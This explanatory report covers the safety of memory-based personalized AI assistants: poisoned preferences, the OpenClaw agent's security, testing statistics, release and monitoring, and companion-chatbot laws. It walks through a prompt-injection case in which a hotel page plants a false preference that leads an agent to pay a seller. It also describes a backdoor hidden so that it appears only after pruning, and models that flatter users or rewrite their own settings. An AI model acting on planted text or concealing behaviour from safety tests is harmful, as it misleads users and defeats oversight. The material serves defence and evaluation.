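Both the second chance and the explanation help the agent resist attacks. On another benchmark, with a smaller agent, attack success fell from 86.5% to 26.0% when the agent received only a safety rating, and to 7.0% when it received the full reasoning.

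The AgenTRIM and TS-Guard results don't show which defence is better. Both tests used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but attack success without a defence was 24.3% in one and 56.2% in the other, so the set-ups must have differed. GPT-4o is also an old model. More importantly, the AgentDojo attacks arrived during the task, and neither test included a preference planted months earlier.

#### Asking the user

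The assistant can ask the user for approval before it makes a payment, sends a message or deletes something. The request should state the exact action and the reason for it: "Pay Norvane Stays £140, non-refundable. Chosen because of a preference saved from a hotel page on 4 December." The nurse could spot the problem from that message, but "Complete booking?" would give him almost no information.

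As with requests to save memories, asking too often would encourage him to approve without reading. Neither Betser and colleagues nor Mou and colleagues tested how often real users catch a bad action, so approval is best used to supplement fixed limits. *Authorization Architectures* also recommends judging such defences by the attacks they stop, the actions they wrongly deny, the delay they add and the burden they place on users.

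### Following the false preference

The table follows the Norvane preference from the hotel page to the payment.

| What happens | Defence | What gets through if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the hotel page | An agent without payment tools does the reading | The page could trigger a payment immediately |
| It proposes a note about Norvane | The software records the page as the source | The note looks like something the nurse said |
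| It files the note | Only the nurse's own statements count as his preferences | The claim enters trusted memory |
| It saves the note | A screen looks for unsupported claims that benefit a seller | The note is available to later sessions |
| His partner asks the same assistant for a hotel | Separate stores | The note affects the partner's bookings too |
| It retrieves the note for the conference booking | A second screen compares it with his past choices | Norvane's rooms go to the top of the list |
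| It prepares to pay | Payment works only for a hotel he chose, up to £150 | It can pay Norvane |
| It calls the payment tool | A guardrail compares the call with his request | The payment goes ahead unless he has to approve it |
| It asks him to approve | The message names the seller, terms and source | He loses the money if the room doesn't exist |
| He notices the charge | The history leads back to the hotel page | The note influences his next booking |

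The guardrail on the payment call is weaker than it looks because the nurse asked for a room, and paying for one fits that request. A guardrail that also reads the poisoned memory may even treat Norvane as his choice. Ma and colleagues' version of ClawGuard, which derived its rules partly from the agent's memory files, failed to stop 72 of 120 attacks. The source record and the rule about preferences are more reliable because they don't require a model to recognize an attack. The spending limit has the same advantage, but it wouldn't stop a bad booking for £140.

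### OpenClaw in practice

The OpenClaw agent stores its knowledge and instructions in several editable text files, which *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) sorts by purpose. MEMORY.md holds facts and preferences the agent has learned, USER.md describes the owner, SOUL.md and AGENTS.md set the agent's character and rules, and a skills folder holds instructions and scripts for particular tasks.

The nurse can search these files for "Norvane", delete the line, and keep dated copies to see what changed. But he has to think to look, and a planted preference may read just like a real one. Any program with write access to his files can also change them. Skills add another risk because their scripts can run on the computer without the model inspecting them.

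OpenClaw's access to the rest of the computer is a bigger concern than its memory files. It can run commands, read and change files, use the network and send messages. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, found that OpenClaw kept passwords and access keys in plain text. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, added a protected store for them, but the store doesn't encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register.

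#### Its current security design

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that attackers can manipulate the model. The owner first decides who can contact the agent, then where it can act, and relies on the model's judgment last. The project supports one person or one mutually trusting team per installation, and recommends separate installations for everyone else.

OpenClaw's longer security guide states plainly that prompt injection "is not solved". The software marks outside text as untrusted before the model reads it, and by default strangers who message the agent need the owner's approval. Several other defaults favour convenience:

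| Setting | Default | Safer choice | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands on the computer | Run without approval | Ask each time, or block them | Unattended work |
| Sandbox, a sealed area for running code | Off | On | Easy access to the user's other files |
| Past sessions | Any agent outside a sandbox can read them all | Each agent reads only its own | Sharing work between agents |
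| Direct messages | All in one session, unless the set-up program separates them by sender | One session per sender | Continuity across channels |

The guide also recommends having a separate agent without powerful tools read outside material and pass on a summary. PrivSep works in much the same way, but half of the attacks in Ma and colleagues' tests still succeeded against it, because a summary can retain a false rule. The advice is sound for preventing immediate actions, but it doesn't keep false preferences out of memory.

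#### Documented problems

The clearest incidents involve skills. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several malicious skills in June, including two that installed password-stealing software on Macs. These were ordinary malware rather than attempts to poison preferences, but a malicious skill can also rewrite the memory files. OpenClaw advises users to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can change them.

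Another weakness let a manipulated model permanently change the agent's own settings. OpenClaw kept a list of settings that the model couldn't change, but developers added new settings faster than they updated the list, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. The security guide now describes a rule that lets the model change only a short list of approved settings. The same approach would suit memory, so that outside text could change a preference only if a rule specifically allowed it.

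The security firm Trail of Bits later found 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, two of them rated high and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the developers fixed every issue they could act on. Some of the flaws let the agent perform a different action from the one a security check had covered. The same kind of flaw could let an agent make a different payment from the one the user approved.

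The count is a poor measure of poisoned memory, because OpenClaw usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also bypasses a login, a policy or a sandbox. A planted preference that leads to a bad booking bypasses none of these, since the agent is using powers its owner gave it.

Safety therefore depends heavily on what the owner connects. OpenClaw advises against mixing work and personal accounts in one installation. If the nurse uses the same agent for ward email and holiday bookings, text on a hotel page could reach an agent that can also read messages about patients.

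## Testing, releasing and monitoring a personalized system

An owner can limit what one agent connects to, but a provider with millions of users has to decide whether the model, memory, filters and guardrails together are fit to release, and then keep checking how the system behaves over months of use.

### Four test conditions

If an assistant like the nurse's agrees with false claims in 12% of its test answers, the developer can't tell from that figure alone whether memory is responsible. The developer should therefore run the test under several conditions.

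| What the model receives | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| The question and the user's own memories | How the finished product behaves |
| The question alone (the stateless baseline) | How often the model fails without personalization |
| The question and another user's memories | How much harm comes from extra text in the prompt, whatever it contains |
| A task that needs a memory, with that memory in the store | Whether the system still uses what it has stored |

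If the failure rate is 4% for the stateless baseline, 5% with another user's memories and 12% with the user's own, only about one percentage point comes from the extra text in the prompt. The other seven come from the content of this user's memories, so shortening the prompt would do little to reduce failures. The borrowed memories should belong to invented users or volunteers, since running one customer's memories through another's session would breach the first customer's privacy.

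Without the helpful tasks, a developer could get a good safety score by switching personalization off. A system that discarded every memory would cut the failure rate in this example from 12% to 4%, but it would also lose important information, such as a user's penicillin allergy. *PersistBench* therefore includes helpful-memory tasks, 13 of which contain similar memories meant to distract the model.

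The tests also need to cover how the system creates memories. PersistBench gives the model a finished set of memories and no tools, so it can't detect faults in the software that writes memories or in an agent that acts on them. A fuller test would simulate weeks of conversation with invented users, let the real memory software record what it normally would, and then ask the test questions. Some of those questions should be harmless requests from users with sensitive facts on record, to catch needless refusals.

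### Counting failures

A model's failure rate depends on how many answers it gives to each question. Suppose 10% of answers are bad, and a question counts as failed if any of three independent answers is bad. The failure rate is then

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

The result is almost three times as high for the same model. The increase depends on how much the failures cluster, because the rate would stay at 10% if the same tenth of the questions went wrong every time. PersistBench's median leakage rate of 53% is based on three answers per question. A model with that score would have a rate per answer of about 22% if its failures were independent, and higher if they clustered.

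For severe harms, it makes sense to count a prompt as failed if any of its answers is bad, because one bad answer can do serious damage. The share of all answers that are bad is a better guide to how often users will run into a problem. A developer can report both, but shouldn't compare one system's failure rate over three answers per prompt with another's over one answer per prompt.

Small test sets can easily miss a real change. To compare failure rates p₁ and p₂ in two separate groups, the approximate number of cases needed in each is

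n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at the usual 5%, so the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size. The formula gives about 1,050 cases per group for a rise from 5% to 8%, and more than 8,000 for a rise from 5% to 6%. With 200 cases per group, the test could reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 13%, but not a much smaller one.

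Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the number needed to detect a change, because only questions with different results affect the comparison. If 4% of answers get worse and 1% get better, detecting the rise in the failure rate from 5% to 8% takes about 430 questions.

Results for the same user tend to be correlated, so many questions about a few users provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. Suppose a test asks 50 questions about each of 21 users, and the correlation between results for the same user is 0.05. The 1,050 questions then provide only as much evidence as 1,050 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 300, independent questions. For personalized systems, adding users is usually more valuable than adding questions per user.

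### Judges and averages

Automated judges make tests of this size practical, but they also make mistakes, such as confusing a loss of ability with a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared a judge that checked for harmful content with one that checked for compliance, and the two gave different results on how fine-tuning had affected the same models.

Suppose 5% of answers are truly bad, and the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. It will report a failure rate of

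0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%

When the true rate is 5%, more than half of the judge's flags are wrong. If the true rate rises to 8%, the rate the judge reports rises from 8.75% to 11%, which is 2.25 points instead of three. Detecting the increase then takes about 2,750 cases per group, compared with 1,050 if the judge made no errors.

If the developer knows both error rates, they can calculate the true rate: (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 5%. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include every test condition, because a judge may make different mistakes when it can read the user's memories.

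An acceptable average can also hide a group that the system serves badly. If 95% of users have a failure rate of 4% and the rest have a rate of 24%, the average is still 5%. Luo and colleagues warn that personalization may work less well for unusual users, because the system has less data from people like them. A developer should report the worst-served groups separately. Small groups need extra test cases, because with 12 failures in 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. Some group will always come last, possibly by chance, so the developer should retest that group on new questions before drawing conclusions.

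### Retesting the parts together

Like combined adapters, a system's memory filter, adapter and guardrail may each pass their own tests and still fail together. For example, a developer might tune a guardrail on the shared model's polite, complete sentences. If the nurse's adapter then makes the model write in clinical abbreviations, the guardrail may no longer detect a dangerous dose. Luo and colleagues say a general weakness of the research is that it mostly analyses personalization methods in isolation.

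#### Pruning

Pruning makes a model smaller and cheaper by setting its least important weights to zero. The simplest method scores each weight by its size, |w|. A method called Wanda also takes account of how strongly some sample data activates the weight's input:

importance = |w| · ‖X‖₂

where ‖X‖₂ is the overall size of that input across the sample. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.2 with an input of size 10 scores 2. Pruning by size alone would remove the smaller weight, but Wanda would remove the larger one.

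The sample data therefore influences what the model loses. Developers have mostly used data on subjects such as maths or code, but Luo and colleagues suggest using one person's data. If that data were the nurse's ordinary chats, weights that matter mainly for refusing dangerous requests might get low scores, because nothing in the chats would activate them.

Luo and colleagues cite research in which pruning disrupted the internal signals needed to detect when a model is lying. They also describe how an attacker can hide harmful behaviour. The attacker predicts which weights pruning will remove, puts the harmful behaviour in the others, and trains the removable weights to mask it. The full model passes its safety tests, but the harmful behaviour appears when a user prunes the model.

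In another study the survey cites, pruning 10% to 30% of the weights with Wanda made models more resistant to jailbreaks. Since pruning can make a model more or less safe, the developer has to test the pruned model itself.

#### Routing between experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. In a personalized version, the choice can also depend on the user. Luo and colleagues describe one design that assigns groups of users to particular experts and another that keeps adjusting the routing while people use the model.

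The router's choices can leak private information. If questions about debt tend to activate the same experts, someone who can see which experts are running may learn the topic of the nurse's question without reading it. Luo and colleagues warn that attackers could even reconstruct sensitive inputs this way. Small changes to an input can also redirect it to experts that give a harmful answer. Defences include encrypting the routing choices or keeping the router on the user's device.

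A test based on the average user could miss a dangerous route that only a few users' requests take. After changing a router, the developer should run the harmful requests through the experts that each group of users usually reaches, and try to infer private facts from the routing record.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Pruning or other compression | Harmful requests, hidden behaviour and helpful tasks, all on the compressed model |
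| Router | Harmful requests for each user group, and attempts to infer inputs from routing |
| Memory software | Leakage, sycophancy, helpful tasks and deletion |
| Shared model beneath existing adapters | All tests, on a sample of adapters that includes unusual users |
| Guardrail | Harmful requests and needless refusals |

### A sample release rule

A developer should set the limits before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to move them. Suppose a developer tests each candidate on 2,000 harmful requests, 200 from each of ten user groups, and on 1,000 cases for each of the other measures. It will release a candidate only if the upper end of each measure's 95% confidence interval is within the limit for that measure. These limits and results are invented, and the upper ends are in brackets.

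| Failure | Limit | Stateless baseline | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 1% | 0.4% (0.8%) | **1.5% (2.1%)** | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| Harmful compliance, worst group | 5% | 1.0% (3.6%) | **4.5% (8.3%)** | 1.5% (4.3%) |
| Cross-domain leakage | 5% | 0% (0.4%) | 3.2% (4.5%) | 2.0% (3.1%) |
| Sycophancy | 10% | 4.0% (5.4%) | 7.5% (9.3%) | 6.0% (7.6%) |
| Failure to use a helpful memory | 15% | **96.0% (97.0%)** | 4.0% (5.4%) | 12.0% (14.2%) |

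The provider rejects candidate A and moves candidate B to a limited release. A complied with harmful requests almost four times as often as the stateless baseline, and even the lower end of the interval for its compliance rate, 1.1%, is above the limit. A is much better at using memories and has a lower average failure rate over the four main measures (about 4%, compared with 5% for B), but an average lets good recall offset harmful answers. The comparison with the baseline suggests that most of the problem comes from personalization, so the developer should look at A's memories before retraining the model.

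The stateless baseline fails only on the last row, because it doesn't use memories. It is the safest of the three on every other measure, so it would have ranked first without that row.

B's 120 missed memories still need a closer look, because some of them could record allergies. A stricter rule would put safety-critical memories in a separate category with a much lower limit on misses.

Other providers could reasonably choose different limits. A companion app for lonely people might need a lower limit for sycophancy, and a medical assistant might need a lower limit for missed memories. Checking that a system meets a very low limit requires a large test, because even if a test of 300 cases finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

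### Releasing in stages

A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will probably not appear in a test of 2,000 requests. The provider would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The provider can therefore release the system in stages, first to staff and volunteers, then to 1% of users, then 10% and finally everyone, while a random group stays on the old version for comparison.

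Each stage has to include people with long histories. The system stores almost no memories about new users, so a week's trial with them would mostly test the stateless baseline.

The provider should also decide in advance what will stop the release. User approval is a poor criterion on its own, since people in the GPT-4o trial seemed to like the version that OpenAI soon withdrew for flattery. *SB 1119* (2026), a chatbot bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites Stanford research that helps explain this, in which users trusted flattering systems more and were more eager to use them again. The same research found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did.

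### Watching for slow changes

Memories accumulate after release and providers update their models, so the system that users have in June may behave quite differently from the one that passed its tests in January. Small weekly changes are easy to miss, even when they add up to a large one. If the sycophancy rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each week, it reaches 8% after 30 weeks.

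The remedy is to compare each week with a fixed starting point and add up the excess. One standard method, called CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 5.5)

Here x_t is the failure rate in week t, in per cent, and 5.5 is the original rate plus a small allowance for chance. If the alarm is set at 3, the total passes it in week 13, when the failure rate is 6.3%. Real weekly rates also vary by chance, so the developer has to balance quick detection against false alarms.

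The provider can collect much of this data without reading customers' chats. It can run invented accounts that hold simulated conversations every week and build up memories, and regularly test them with the same questions. These accounts will reveal changes in the software, but not how real people's behaviour changes in response to it.

### Emotional dependence

A lonely user may come to rely on an assistant that remembers every bad day and is always available. Hours spent chatting are a weak sign of this, because much of that time may be for work. Stronger signs in the nurse's case would be cancelling plans with friends to keep chatting, or telling the assistant things he no longer tells anyone else. The provider should also monitor the assistant, for example by checking whether it discourages people from seeking help elsewhere.

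In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Language models graded the new test sets by checking whether answers broke OpenAI's policies. These tests measure the model's behaviour, but not whether users became less dependent.

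OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show heightened emotional attachment in a given week, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. If the share has stayed the same, this small percentage would amount to about 1.35 million people.

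A single conversation often contains too little evidence to recognize the risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates designed to detect danger that emerges gradually. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that memory could improve responses by adding context from past conversations. The nurse's assistant might then detect that his messages have become more hopeless over a month, but it would have to keep and analyse some of his most private conversations.

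### What monitoring costs in privacy

False alarms are a bigger problem in detecting heightened attachment than in checking ages, because heightened attachment is so rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with heightened attachment and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would find 1,350 of the 1,500 affected people and flag almost 10,000 others. If employees read the chats of everyone flagged, nearly nine in ten of those people would not have heightened attachment.

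Monitoring the whole population reveals much less about each user than monitoring individuals. If each user adds at most one to a weekly count, the provider can add random noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 and publish the total with differential privacy at an ε of 1. To keep ε at 1 over a year of weekly counts, the provider would need to raise the standard deviation to about 74. That is about 5% of a count of 1,500, so the trend would remain visible. The noise protects users' privacy in the published count, but software still has to read their chats to calculate the count.

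A sensible compromise is to use noisy totals to find trends, then use invented accounts or volunteers to investigate them. When an individual seems to be in danger, the assistant can offer help within the conversation without sending the chat to an employee. The provider could limit human review to severe and urgent cases and set a short deadline for deleting the records. Some people would still get help too late because the provider would be looking at fewer chats.

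### Responding to incidents and rolling back

When something goes wrong, the fastest response may be to switch off the faulty part. A provider can temporarily turn off personalization and serve everyone the stateless baseline. This stops leaks and flattery that come from memory, but the assistant also loses access to remembered allergies and other warnings, so it should tell users that it can't currently use what it remembers.

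Restoring the previous model is often not enough. Suppose a flattering version runs for ten days and writes a note that the nurse has developed a profitable betting system. If the provider restores the old model but leaves the note, the old model will read it. The provider should therefore label each memory with the software version that wrote it.

| What needs reversing | How to reverse it | What may remain |
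|---|---|---|
| Shared model | Restore the last version that passed | Notes that the faulty version wrote |
| Adapter | Restore the copy that matches the restored model | Ratings from the faulty period, which could bring the problem back in later training |
| Memories | Withhold notes from the faulty period and rewrite them from what the user said | Summaries that drew on the bad notes |
| Agent's actions | Cancel bookings and request refunds | Sent messages and final payments |

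The provider has to roll back adapters and models together, because each adapter was trained to work with a particular set of shared weights. For every release, it should keep a list of the exact model, adapters, memory software, router and guardrail that it tested together. Before putting a restored backup into use, it also has to reapply every deletion request it has received since the backup was made. Otherwise, a rollback could bring back the gambling history that the nurse asked the provider to erase.

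The provider then needs to find and inform the people affected, add the failure to its tests and repeat the staged release. It could rehearse a rollback on invented accounts to check whether the whole process works before anyone depends on it.

### Legal duties for companion chatbots and minors

Memory can bring a general assistant under laws on companion chatbots. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. The state's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires a protocol for suicide and self-harm and, from July 2027, annual reports to the state. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

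Governor Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026. Companies must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Companies that allow children must also assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Changing the memory software could plausibly count as a substantial modification, which is another reason to keep records of combined tests.

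New York followed in October with a law that restricts memory even more directly. The main duties that affect personalization are:

| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Most duties from July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Memory | Off by default for children, and only a parent can change this | For minors, no use of health or personal matters from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Users must have full control over their personal data |
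| Flattery and dependence | Reasonable measures to prevent excessive flattery and fostering reliance in children | No flattery or sycophancy towards minors | A reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a pop-up when there are signs of dependence |
| Enforcement or response | Independent audits, incident reports and lawsuits by families | Lawsuits by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation | Platforms must detect distress and intervene in crises |

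Eichen and Leong describe the California duties, as does the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, which summarizes the bill as passed. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms that a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, can sue. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes the Chinese rules, which don't cover customer service, work assistance or education. China also bans AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

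Other states are adding their own requirements. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws it compared require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a way to escalate repeated or severe warning signs. A company can't do this well if it treats each conversation separately.

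New York's memory rule could make some answers less safe. In the law's text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the rule has no exception for facts that protect the user. If a 15-year-old mentions a peanut allergy on Monday, the assistant apparently can't use that fact when the teenager asks for a recipe on Wednesday. The rule also affects adults, because a company can use such memories only after checking that the user isn't a minor. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't need government identification, and then delete the age data.

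Flattery is also hard to turn into a legal test. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Gluck questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A June draft of California's law defined excessive sycophancy more specifically, as validation that promotes engagement and is likely to impair the user's autonomy or choices. A developer could at least write test questions from that definition.

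New York courts can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. If a provider used such data to train its shared weights instead of separate adapters, it could lose the model that all its customers use.
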